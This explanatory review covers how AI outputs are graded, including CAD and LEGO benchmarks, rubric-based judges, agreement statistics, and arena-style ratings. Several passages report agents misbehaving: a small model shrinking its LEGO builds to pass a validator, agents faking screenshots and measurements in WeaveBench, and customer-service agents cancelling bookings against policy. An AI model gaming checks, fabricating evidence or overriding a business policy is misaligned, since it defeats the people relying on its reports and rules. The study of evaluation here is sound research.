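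To check whether the tests match human judgement, five postgraduate researchers with experience in computer vision and CAD reviewed 125 outputs. They opened each model in CAD software and decided whether it met every requirement in the prompt. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By majority vote, 98 of the 125 outputs met the prompt.

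Mallis and colleagues then used ROC-AUC to measure how well different scores separate the two groups. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores better than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| CADTestBench requirement score | 0.848 |
| Vision model that grades pictures of the object | 0.68 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.674 |
| CLIP score, from a model that matches pictures with text | 0.59 |

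The tests have a clear lead, although the comparison rests on only 27 bad outputs. The instructions also favoured the tests, because they required the experts to treat everything the prompt left open as a free choice, which is the principle behind the tests. An engineer deciding whether to manufacture a part might also care about things nobody wrote down.

Tests can still reject a legitimate variant if their author reads too much into the request. One prompt in the benchmark asks for a three-step pedestal, made by stacking three ever smaller rectangles and extruding the outline. Two of its tests require exactly 10 flat faces and 24 edges. A staircase that rises on one side has those counts, but the prompt also allows the rectangles to be centred on each other, like a winner's podium with steps on both sides, which gives 14 faces and 36 edges. The revision process could not reveal the problem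 because the only correct designs it used were copies of a single reference. Adding a few correct designs of different shapes would help expose such tests.

### LMBuild and objects that have to work

The objects in CADTestBench are mostly simple single parts. Liu and colleagues tested 30 systems on 200 objects, including furniture, vehicles and laboratory instruments. The agent receives an object's name and picture. It can take parts from a catalogue or create its own. It must declare each part's role and material, the joints and the order of assembly.

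LMBuild scores the result at four levels, with three measures each, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the range of average scores for four leading models: Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI.

| Level | Measure | Basis of the score | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Connectivity | Rules | 82.4–86.8 |
| Soundness | Freedom from collisions | Rules | 95.6–97.4 |
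| Soundness | Stability | Rules | 84.0–87.5 |
| Function | Suitable geometry | Rules | 48.9–63.0 |
| Function | Functional parts | Rules | 38.8–45.3 |
| Function | Joints and their motion | Rules | 38.0–42.7 |
| Design | Division into parts | Half judges, half rules | 75.2–77.6 |
| Design | Aesthetics | Judges | 69.3–71.2 |
| Design | Match with the intended design | Three quarters judges, one quarter rules | 66.1–74.9 |
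| Realisation | Assembly order | Rules | 58.7–69.0 |
| Realisation | Materials | Rules | 76.1–87.5 |
| Realisation | Operability | Rules and simulation | 19.1–22.1 |

Stability, for example, can be measured from geometry alone. If a lamp's centre of mass is 30 cm above the floor and 10 cm inside the nearest edge of its base, the lamp tips over at an angle of arctan(10/30), or about 18°. The verifier compares this with the angle for a real lamp, within limits, so that a floor lamp doesn't have to be as stable as a sofa. It does the same for the sideways push at the top that would tip the object over.

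Operability combines several tests for each thing the object should be able to do. A desk drawer, for example, has to exist, connect to the frame and slide. A physics simulator, MuJoCo, drives the joint and measures how far it moves. For objects on wheels, it applies a horizontal force equal to 10% of the object's weight for 1.5 seconds and measures how far they roll. Each capability gets the score of its weakest test. If the drawer exists and is connected but slides only 30% of the way, the capability scores 0.3, whereas averaging the three tests would give 0.77.

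This makes operability much stricter than the collision measure, which is the share of neighbouring pairs of parts without a serious overlap. Scores of 20 for operability and 96 for collisions therefore don't mean that models are almost five times better at avoiding collisions. Counts of failed objects are easier to interpret. For the four leading models, no capability worked at all in 30.0% to 35.5% of objects, and a required moving part was missing in about half or more. These counts support the conclusion that function is the larger problem, but soundness is not quite solved either. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9 on collisions, yet 13.0% of its objects contained interpenetrating parts and 21.0% were not fully connected. A high average can hide a fault that spoils the whole object, as it can with TravelPlanner's micro pass rate.

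Nine of the twelve measures use no judge when they score an object. The other three use two vision models, whose scores Liu and colleagues adjusted to match human ratings on a small sample. But AI models also helped decide what the nine rule-based measures should look for. Qwen3.5-27B extracted statements about typical parts and motions from Wikipedia and related sources, each with a supporting quotation, and Gemma-4-31B checked them. Both models were also among the 30 systems tested. The resulting specification for an oven includes a rotating rotisserie spit, which many good ovens lack, so a rule-based score can still reflect a model's mistake.

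When Liu and colleagues added the functional requirements to the prompt, the score for functional parts rose by 10.3 points and operability by 12.0. This suggests that agents fail partly because they don't work out for themselves what an object needs. However, the added text came from the same specification that the verifier uses, so the agents also learned what would be tested.

### Giving the agent the results of the checks

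A verifier can also help an agent while it works. BrickWright gives the agent building functions for LEGO models, such as one that snaps two matching connectors together, and a validator that reports collisions, floating parts and disconnected groups. The agent writes a program, runs the validator and corrects the faults. Once everything passes, it looks at a rendered picture of the model before submitting it.

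Pun and colleagues tried this on 512 prompts. A design counted as valid if it used only real parts and none of them collided or floated.

| AI model | Neither tool | Building functions only | Validator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.6% | 52.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.8% | 58.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.1% | 77.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.3% | – | – | 100% |

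With both tools, agents ran the validator only two to five times per model on average, and for GPT-6 Astra the cost rose only from $1.21 to $1.28. But the 100% result should be read with caution, because the validator that agents used to decide when to stop was also used to measure their success. A person experienced with LEGO reviewed some of the reported faults to remove false alarms, but this review could not find faults that the validator had missed.

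The results for GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, also show how an agent can satisfy a validator without doing the job well. With neither the validator nor the building functions, Luna used an average of 21.1 parts, and few of its brick models were valid. With only the validator, nearly all were valid, but the average fell to 7.2 parts. A handful of bricks is easy to connect without a collision. An automatic score for how well the picture matches the prompt also fell, from 0.65 to 0.33. With both the validator and the building functions, Luna used 27.4 parts and the score rose to 0.69. With the validator alone, the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol still built large models that were faithful to the prompt.

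CADSmith combines measurements with a judge. Claude Sonnet writes the CAD program, and the CAD kernel measures the solid's dimensions and volume, counts its faces and checks whether it is closed. Claude Opus, a stronger model, receives these results with the prompt, the code and pictures from three angles. It either accepts the part or explains what is wrong so that another agent can revise the code, up to five times. A part that is not closed fails even if the judge accepts it.

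Barkley and colleagues compared this system with a version whose judge saw no pictures, and with a single unaided attempt by Claude Sonnet.

| Version | Programs that ran | Median Chamfer distance | Mean Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 95% | 0.55 | 28.37 |
| CADSmith without pictures | 99% | 0.48 | 18.19 |
| CADSmith with pictures | 100% | 0.48 | 0.74 |

On the 25 hardest parts, removing the pictures raised the mean Chamfer distance from 1.42 to 49.68. Barkley and colleagues argue that a part can have a plausible volume and outer dimensions but still have the wrong shape, which is obvious in a picture. But the median over all 100 parts was the same with and without pictures, so the difference comes from a few very bad parts. A single part with a Chamfer distance of about 1,200 could produce the whole increase on the hardest parts. The researchers also report that the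 pictures made little difference on simpler parts. This is hard to reconcile with their overall mean of 18.19 without pictures, which implies a mean of roughly 8 on the simpler parts, compared with 0.5 with pictures.

Pictures helped less in the experiment by Mallis and colleagues. When they gave GPT-5.2 four views of its own design, its pass rate rose from 48.0% to 48.5% on detailed prompts and stayed at 69.5% on abstract ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more from writing and running its own tests and printing intermediate measurements, which raised its pass rate from 58.0% to 62.5% on detailed prompts and from 71.5% to 81.0% on abstract ones. The two experiments differ in several ways, including that CADSmith sent its pictures to a separate, stronger judge and that its hardest parts were more complex than most of the objects in CADTestBench.

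Extra rounds of feedback do not always help much. In LMBuild, where agents could already run a checking tool while they worked, three rounds of revision improved the results by only about 2% overall. After each round, agents received new pictures and a list of faults covering collisions, loose parts and faulty joints, but an agent that doesn't know how a mechanism works needs more than this to design a better one.

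CADSmith's judge and measurements also missed some faults. A quadcopter frame passed on the first attempt despite small gaps between its arms and central hub. The frame overlapped with the reference by 98.5%, and the gaps were hard to see in the pictures. A test that counts the solids would catch the gaps if they completely separate the arms from the hub. A similar test helped one of Mallis and colleagues' agents find that its design was two separate solids, and the agent moved the parts until they overlapped.

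### What a simulation leaves out

BrickWright does not check whether a LEGO model is stable or can be assembled in a workable order. LMBuild checks both to some extent, but its stability measure covers only tipping, not sliding, bending, impacts, breakage, joint strength or wear.

Its simulation of moving parts simplifies the object further. It treats every part as rigid and as dense as water, whatever material the agent chose. The simulator replaces most shapes with their convex hulls, which fill in hollows and notches as a tight wrapping would. It also scales the force that drives a joint to the weight of the moving part, so a lid can pass even if it is too heavy for anyone to lift. Liu and colleagues can test thousands of objects in the same way because of these simplifications, but they describe the measures as proxies that still need to be validated by making and using real objects.

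Passing a well-chosen test of this kind is necessary but not sufficient. A stool that tips over under its own weight is useless. But the test covers only the ways of failing that the simulator represents. A stool with legs as thin as pencils can have the same footprint and centre of mass as a sturdy one, and so get the same stability score, but it would break when someone sat on it.

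## Grading whether the output means what was asked

If a customer asks for a milking stool with a heart cut into the seat, the result can pass every geometric test and still be the wrong stool. A program can count the legs, but a grader has to look at the result to recognise the heart. An AI judge could give the stool a single mark, such as 7 out of 10, but nobody could tell from that mark what was missing. Researchers therefore often split the judgement into many small yes/no questions. For pictures, a language model can derive these questions from the request. For the files and changes an agent leaves behind, graders more often use a rubric.

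### Questions that depend on each other

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for testing image generators. Its name comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on the meaning of sentences inspired it. A language model breaks the request into simple claims of four kinds: entities (there is a motorcycle), attributes (it is blue), relations (it stands by some doors) and features of the whole picture (the lighting is bright). The language model then turns each claim into a yes/no question and records which questions depend on others. A vision model answers the questions by looking at the picture.

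Each question should cover only one fact. If the answer to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" is no, the motorcycle may be missing or it may be the wrong color. The questions also shouldn't overlap, because a fact covered by two questions counts twice.

The dependencies resolve contradictory answers. For one picture, a vision model answered no to "Is there a car?" and yes to "Is the car playing soccer?". The method counts a no to the first question as a no to the second as well.

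One of the researchers' examples is the request "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors". If the picture shows a blue bicycle in front of paint-chipped doors, the questions and answers might be as follows.

| Question | Depends on | Vision model's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a motorcycle? | – | No | No |
| 2. Is the motorcycle blue? | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3. Is the motorcycle parked? | 1 | Yes | No |
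| 4. Are there doors? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Is the paint on the doors chipped? | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Is the motorcycle by the doors? | 1 and 4 | Yes | No |

The score is the share of questions that count as yes, here two of six, or 33%, because one missing entity fails four questions. Without the dependencies, the picture would score 83% even though its main subject is missing. Cho and colleagues also tried leaving out the dependent questions instead of failing them, which would give two out of three, or 67%.

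A low score seems right for this picture, but the penalty for a missing object depends on how many details the request gives about it. For the request "a castle, and in front of it a small red wooden cart with two wheels", two of the seven questions involve the castle (whether it exists and whether the cart is in front of it), and six involve the cart. A picture with no castle therefore scores five out of seven and a picture with no cart scores one out of seven, though few people would consider the cart so much more important.

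To test the method, Cho and colleagues had people answer the same questions about pictures from three image generators. The best vision model, PaLI, gave the same answer as people 73.8% of the time with the dependencies and 65.2% without them. Part of this gain probably comes from the instructions, which told people to mark a question about a missing object as invalid. The dependencies barely changed the correlation between the total score and people's overall ratings of the pictures (0.571 with them and 0.570 without). They are therefore more useful for finding what is wrong with a picture than for ranking pictures.

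Experts reviewed the questions for 30 requests and found that 96.5% covered a single fact and 97.5% did not duplicate another question. PaLI's answers were less reliable. They matched people's answers on 83.6% of questions about colour, 67.4% of those about number and only 13.7% of those about written text. The last figure was so low because PaLI answered yes for almost any picture with some text in it. For one generator, it accepted the text in 70.6% of cases, while people accepted it in 5.1%.

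Vision models have become much better at reading since 2023, but some disagreements between the model and people came from how the question was interpreted. When asked whether a sign said "no dogs", the model answered yes and people answered no, because they took the question to mean that the sign should say nothing else. People also disagreed among themselves about questions such as whether a city was "highly detailed". Splitting a request into questions does not remove the need to interpret it, and some of the resulting questions are about taste. The method is still used, for example in BrickBench, a benchmark for LEGO models.

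### Rubrics for files and other changes

An agent may produce a spreadsheet, a set of slides and an email to a client. A rubric might cover whether a change to the growth rate carries through to every sheet, whether the slides show the same figures as the spreadsheet, and whether the agent sent the email. A grader can't check most of these points from a picture of the result.

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI judges apply such rubrics. They built BankerVerifierBench from 24 investment-banking tasks of a kind that takes a banker five hours on average. Each task comes with one agent's finished work and a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria, 2,464 in all. Two practising investment bankers independently marked every criterion as met or unmet, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 66.3% of the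 criteria were met.

The researchers first worked out what a judge has to do to decide these criteria, such as recalculate a figure, trace a number from one file to another or inspect a page layout. From this they derived three design principles:

1. The judge should choose for itself which files to open and what to check, because similar criteria can require quite different steps.
2. It should work in the agent's own environment, with the original files and tools but no ability to change anything. Converting a spreadsheet to plain text, for example, can lose the formulas and the layout.
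3. It should receive written guidance on the conventions of the field, such as when accountants use a minus sign.

They built a judge called Gandalf on these principles and compared it with three existing ones. All four used the same AI model, Gemini 3 Flash. The table also includes a second set of 24 tasks, in which agents managed people's calendars, messages and bookings. The costs are for judging all 24 banking tasks once.

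| Judge | What it examines | Wrong verdicts, banking | Cost, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Original files and tools, in any order | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the files that changed | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The record of the agent's steps, without the files | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, in a planned sequence of steps | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% |

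Archipelago did nearly as well as Gandalf on the banking tasks but made four times as many errors on the personal ones. Many criteria for the personal tasks concern what the agent did with its tools, such as whether it sent a message, and extracted text is poor evidence of that.

The evidence for the individual principles is weaker than the comparison suggests. When Dücker and colleagues removed Gandalf's written guidance or its access to financial data tools, its accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason is that the agents had already saved the data they used, and many criteria stated the expected figure. Another group had built RewardKit, a judge that also opens the original files and chooses its own steps. With the same AI models, it was about as accurate as Gandalf and cost 24% to 44% less. Gandalf's accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from its freedom to inspect the original work.

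The finished files can also mislead a judge that doesn't know how the agent produced them. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 114 tasks that require both a graphical desktop and a command line. Its judge splits each deliverable into small clauses, such as a required file format or number of items, and must cite evidence for its verdict on each, for example a line in a file or a detail in a screenshot. It also reads the record of the agent's steps to look for shortcuts such as faked screenshots and made-up measurements. GPT-5.5 passed 61 tasks (53.5%) when the judge considered only the outcome, and 38 (33.3%) when it also audited the steps.

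### Measuring a judge with F1

About two thirds of the banking criteria are met, so a judge that marked everything as met would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore use F1 as their main measure and calculate it for the unmet criteria. F1 combines two quantities:

- Precision is the share of the criteria the judge marks as unmet that really are unmet.
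- Recall is the share of the truly unmet criteria that the judge finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low. Gandalf marked an average of 827.6 criteria as unmet per pass through all 24 tasks and was right about 716.3 of them, which gives a precision of 86.6%. The bankers' labels contain 831 unmet criteria, so its recall was 86.2% and its F1 was 0.864.

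A judge that marks everything as met has an F1 of 0. One that marks everything as unmet has a recall of 100% and a precision of 33.7%, which gives an F1 of 0.504, so a score of 0.5 on this dataset is no evidence that a judge can tell met from unmet.

Archipelago's F1 was 0.852, close enough to Gandalf's that the difference could be due to chance. Gandalf was therefore about as accurate, at one fifth of the cost. Archipelago and AutoRubric call the AI model separately for every criterion and resend the evidence each time. With the more expensive GPT-5.4, AutoRubric cost $189 on a single task. Gandalf grades about half a rubric in one session and can reuse what it has already read. In a separate test, smaller batches of 16 criteria raised Gandalf's F1 from 0.862 to 0.880 and its cost from $10.16 to $25.72.

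Two judges with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. The next table shows Gandalf's results with different AI models.

| Model inside Gandalf | F1 | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 115 | 111 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.849 | 22 | 266 |

GPT-6.1 Sol made far fewer false accepts but more than twice as many false rejects. A developer using the judge to train an agent might still prefer it despite its slightly lower F1, because false accepts reward bad work, while false rejects mostly slow learning.

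### When splitting the judgement makes it worse

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found evidence against splitting up the grading. They tested five ways of setting up an AI judge on four sets of expert-graded answers, which covered persuasive essays, two areas of biology, and attempts to get harmful answers from AI models. A judge that received one complete rubric and gave one score usually came closest to the experts' grades. Judges that graded separate parts of each criterion did consistently worse. Using a list of separate items sometimes worked better for small models or for tasks with many specific criteria, but it had no consistent advantage.

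The two sets of results are compatible because they measure success differently. An expert who marks an essay forms an overall impression, in which a hopeless argument can outweigh neat paragraphs. To reproduce that mark from separate parts, a judge would need the weight the expert gives to each part. In BankerVerifierBench, people graded each criterion separately, so the judge only has to match those individual grades. The benchmark does not test whether the sum of the verdicts predicts a client's acceptance of the work, which is where rubrics fell short for the Remote Labor Index.

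### Who should write the rubric, and what kappa measures

Experts' time is expensive, so developers often ask an AI model to write the rubric. *Beyond Binary Correctness* (Chandwani and Gupta, 2026) compared expert-written and model-written rubrics in its benchmark, LH-Bench. In one part, agents turn user-interface designs from Figma into working web pages. Three AI judges from different companies read the record of each run and scored the agent's process from 1 to 5. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.60 with rubrics by experienced front-end engineers and 0.46 with rubrics by a language model.

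Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The scale is the same as for Fleiss's kappa, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two bankers in BankerVerifierBench agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. If each had randomly marked 66.3% of them as met, they would have agreed on 0.663² + 0.337², or 55.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.82. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all verdicts are the same, as in the Remote Labor Index.

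For scores from 1 to 5, this formula would penalize a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. Chandwani and Gupta instead used quadratic weights, which make the penalty proportional to the square of the difference, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. This weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the graders to the average squared difference expected by chance.

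The rise in the judges' agreement from 0.46 to 0.60 is substantial, but it may not come from the engineers' expertise. The engineers wrote four rubrics and the language model wrote eight, so the judges may have agreed more because they had fewer and clearer things to score. A fair test would have the engineers and the model write the same number of rubrics.

AI judges can also agree with each other but disagree with people. An expert compared pairs of the web pages without knowing which agent had made them. On individual runs, the kappa between the expert and the AI judges was only 0.08 for the pages and 0.06 for the way the agents had worked. Their overall rankings were more alike, since both put Google's agent behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence is limited to one expert, but it suggests that the judges are better suited to comparing agents over many tasks than to deciding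 whether a particular page is good.

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher kappa of 0.93. Many of its 138 tasks involve building games, websites and other software. To check the AI judges, four experts scored the results of 50 tasks from 0 to 10 using the same rubrics. The 0.93 measures agreement between people and AI judges, while the 0.60 in LH-Bench measures agreement among AI judges, so the difference doesn't show that *AgencyBench*'s judges are much better. *AgencyBench* also doesn't state whether its kappa is weighted, which can greatly change the result. In the invented example below, grader B always gives one point more than grader A.

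| Grader A | Grader B | Unweighted kappa | Kappa with quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | −0.29 | 0.57 |

In the first row, the graders never give the same score, so the unweighted kappa is 0. The weighted kappa is 0.94 because a one-point difference is small compared with the range of scores. In the second row, the graders differ by just as much, but the outputs are closer in quality, so the weighted kappa falls to 0.57. A benchmark whose outputs range from broken to excellent will therefore tend to have a higher weighted kappa than one whose outputs are all mediocre, even if its judges are no more precise. In LH-Bench, the three agents' average scores ranged from 2.80 to 3.27 out of 5.

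### Consistent judges and correct judges

tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of a database, makes it possible to compare a judge with a program on the same work. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 of its conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini read each conversation and the agent's tool calls, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. It did this twice for every conversation and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2% of cases.

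| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark passes** | 1,136 | 17 |
| **Benchmark fails** | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed 95.6% of all conversations, which explains much of its consistency. Two sets of verdicts with about that pass rate would agree roughly 90% of the time by chance. The figures in the table give a kappa of only 0.07 between the judge and the benchmark. Because the judge usually repeats its verdicts, it also repeats its errors, so taking the majority verdict over several runs will not remove them.

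The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an agent benchmark in which correcting a fault in the database scoring cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 conversations independently and then resolved their disagreements. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, the benchmark's scoring agreed with their labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 81.8% of cases, and the judge agreed in 58.4%. Nearly all the judge's errors were false accepts.

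The judge passed all 11 labelled conversations in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In one typical case, a customer asks to cancel a booking that the airline's policy does not allow them to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Long conversations had been shortened before the judge received them, but it still passed 10 of the 11 when given the full text.

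Im also applied a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The rule caught all 11 cases, as expected, because Im counted a case among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is exactly what the rule tests. It is more informative that the rule rarely marked good work as a failure. The next table compares the rule with judges that received the full conversations.

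| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 | Agreement with people on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

The policy document did not help the weaker judge and made the stronger one so strict that it failed most of the correct conversations. The human labellers judged compliance by the final result and ignored mistakes that the agent had corrected, but the model may have counted them, which could explain part of its strictness. People also found the policy hard to apply, and the two labellers' kappa for policy compliance was only 0.31 even after they had agreed on this criterion.

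Missing evidence can also cause false rejects. In another part of the experiment, an AI model checked each change before it took effect, but it was given only the first 800 characters of each message. It rejected a legitimate change to an order five times. The last four times, its stated reason was that nothing confirmed the order was still pending, but the order's pending status appeared at character 950.

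The simple rule requires one fact per task, whether the agent should change anything. The benchmark supplies this fact, and Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request. That would work for a question about opening hours. But whether an agent should cancel a flight depends on the ticket and the circumstances, so the company would need a more complex program or a person to decide.

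The rule also doesn't check what the change contains. An agent that moves a booking to the wrong day still passes, because the task called for a change and the agent made one. People found 53 conversations in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, and the rule flagged only 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong.

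Adding rules can catch more kinds of error, but each rule also rejects some valid work. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a set of eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of two other types. An additional rule about the required order of steps caught all 50 faults in which an agent used the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's own checker had passed.

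## Grading design quality and taste

A web page can contain everything the client asked for, work perfectly and still look cluttered or dated. Graders disagree more about how good a design looks, which is partly a matter of taste, than about whether it has a specific feature, such as a heart in the seat of a stool. Most of the evidence on grading design comes from web pages and app screens, because AI models can write them as code and people can judge them in a browser.

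### Grades and comparisons

The simplest way to grade a page is to give it a score. For games and web pages in *AgencyBench*, one AI judge reads the code and another looks at screenshots and recordings. Each scores the work from 0 to 10, and Li and colleagues average the two scores.

Such a score depends on the grader's idea of what a 7 looks like, and graders differ. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers compare the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. For each pair, the designers chose the better screen and rated it "better" or "much better". One designer used "much better" for one pair, and another used it for 562. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, but they agreed on both the screen and the strength of the preference only 38.6% of the time.

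AI judges also have trouble with rating scales. *WebVR* (2026), a benchmark in which models recreate web pages from videos, reports that judges without a rubric gave inflated scores that varied little between models of quite different quality. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), a study of facial attractiveness, found that three of four AI models agreed with individual people on how to rank faces at least as well as people agreed with each other, but all four agreed poorly with people on the actual scores.

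In a pairwise comparison, the grader only has to decide which of two outputs is better. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 654 pairs of web applications for which experts had picked a winner or declared a tie. Judges that saw both applications at once agreed with the experts more often than when they scored each one separately, by more than 8 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 60.9% to 70.3%, the highest of any model. Always picking the second application would have matched the experts 42% of the time.

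### From votes to ratings

With 17 systems there are 136 possible pairs for every task, so benchmarks usually collect votes on only some of them. They then use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into one rating per system. In its Elo form, which uses the scale familiar from chess, the probability that system i beats system j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two ratings. If i is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^−0.25 is about 0.562, so the probability that i wins is 1/1.562, or 64%. If i is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and the probability is 1/1.1, or 91%. Each additional 400 points multiplies i's odds of winning by ten.

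A program fits the model by searching for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the gap is about 100 points. The model also predicts results for systems that were never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 300 points above C, A should beat C 91% of the time. Statisticians often write the same model with powers of e, and *JudgeArena* (2026) converts the ratings from that version to Elo by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174.

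Ratings from few votes are imprecise. Design Arena, a public voting site, considers a rating reliable after about 200 comparisons, according to Sacra's *Design Arena* (2026). If a system wins half of 200 independent comparisons, its win rate still has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or almost 50 Elo points.

### The best of a poor field

Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every system's rating would not change them. This means that no particular rating shows that work is "good enough for a client", and the highest-rated system is only the one that wins most often against the others.

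People who compared AI-built web applications in WebDev Arena could also vote that both were bad. *WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, reports that 18% of votes were of this kind, often because the code did not run. The researchers count these votes as ties, so the Bradley–Terry model treats a tie between two broken applications the same as a tie between two excellent ones.

One remedy is to enter a professional's work in the contest. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) did this for 33 real client briefs and collected 4,311 blind votes from 68 professional designers. The table shows six of the 17 competitors, with the last column calculated from the formula.

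| Competitor | Rating | Predicted wins against the human design |
|---|---|---|
| Gestalt, an unreleased system | 1931 | 75% |
| Human design | 1739 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1713 | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1638 | 36% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1366 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1121 | 3% |

The human design gives the scale a reference point, although another designer's work might have placed higher or lower. The human design's lead over Fable 5.2 is too small to be meaningful, since the margins of error for their overall win rates overlap (71–78% and 69–76%).

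Ratings from different leaderboards are not comparable. The designers at Contra Labs put Gemini 4 Carbon twelfth and Gemini 4 Argon sixteenth in this table's full ranking. But Carbon was first in the general text ranking of Arena, a large public voting site, in the week to 22 November 2026, with 1527 points to Argon's 1520, according to a Chinese technology site's weekly summary, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A 7-point gap means that Carbon should win 51% of direct comparisons with Argon.

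### What graders see

Design Arena shows voters anonymous designs two at a time and pairs winners and losers again until four designs are ranked. In WebDev Arena, a user types a request, tries two anonymous applications and votes for one. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* explains that WebDev Arena's successor, Code Arena, asks voters to consider function, usability and fidelity to the request as well as design and taste. A single vote covers all of these, so an attractive page with a broken menu can get the same rating as a plain page that works.

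The question put to judges also matters. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers chose which of two sets of designs they would hand to the client, which directs attention to professional use rather than personal preference. The paper's own system, Design Anything, won 82% of comparisons against one rival and 51% against the strongest, which won 37%, with 12% ties. Choosing a set does not show that the designer would actually have sent it to a client.

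AI judges may see the code, a picture or both. The table shows how often three judges in *WebDevJudge* agreed with the experts when comparing pairs.

| Judge | Screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

The experts considered both how the applications looked and whether they worked, and the screenshot showed only the opening screen. This helps explain why the code was more useful than the screenshot for judging a web page. The screenshot would probably matter more for judging looks alone.

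Li and colleagues also had an agent operate the *WebDevJudge* applications in a browser, but it did not beat the best judges that worked from code and a screenshot. In a separate test of whether particular features worked, 82% of the features the agent accepted did work, compared with 72% for GPT-4.1 reading the code. However, the agent accepted only 70% of the working features, while GPT-4.1 accepted 90%. The agent sometimes got lost and reported working features as broken, while GPT-4.1 accepted code that looked right but failed when run.

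### Biases of AI judges and their remedies

Bias from presentation order is the easiest to measure, because one can swap the two outputs and ask again. When asked directly for a preference in *WebDevJudge*, GPT-4.1 chose whichever application came second in 15.8% of pairs and whichever came first in 0.9%. DeepSeek-V3 chose the second in 4.3% and the first in 11.6%. The judges were explicitly told to ignore the order, and the affected pairs were no more likely than others to be ties.

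Swapping the order changed GPT-4.1's overall agreement with the experts by only 0.3 points, because the better application came first about as often as second and the errors mostly cancelled out. Individual verdicts are less trustworthy than this small change suggests. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the answers conflict, which doubles the number of judgements needed. Order also affects scores. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026) reports that in 54,334 judgements of AI models' answers, the first answer shown averaged 7.87 out of 10 and the last 7.73.

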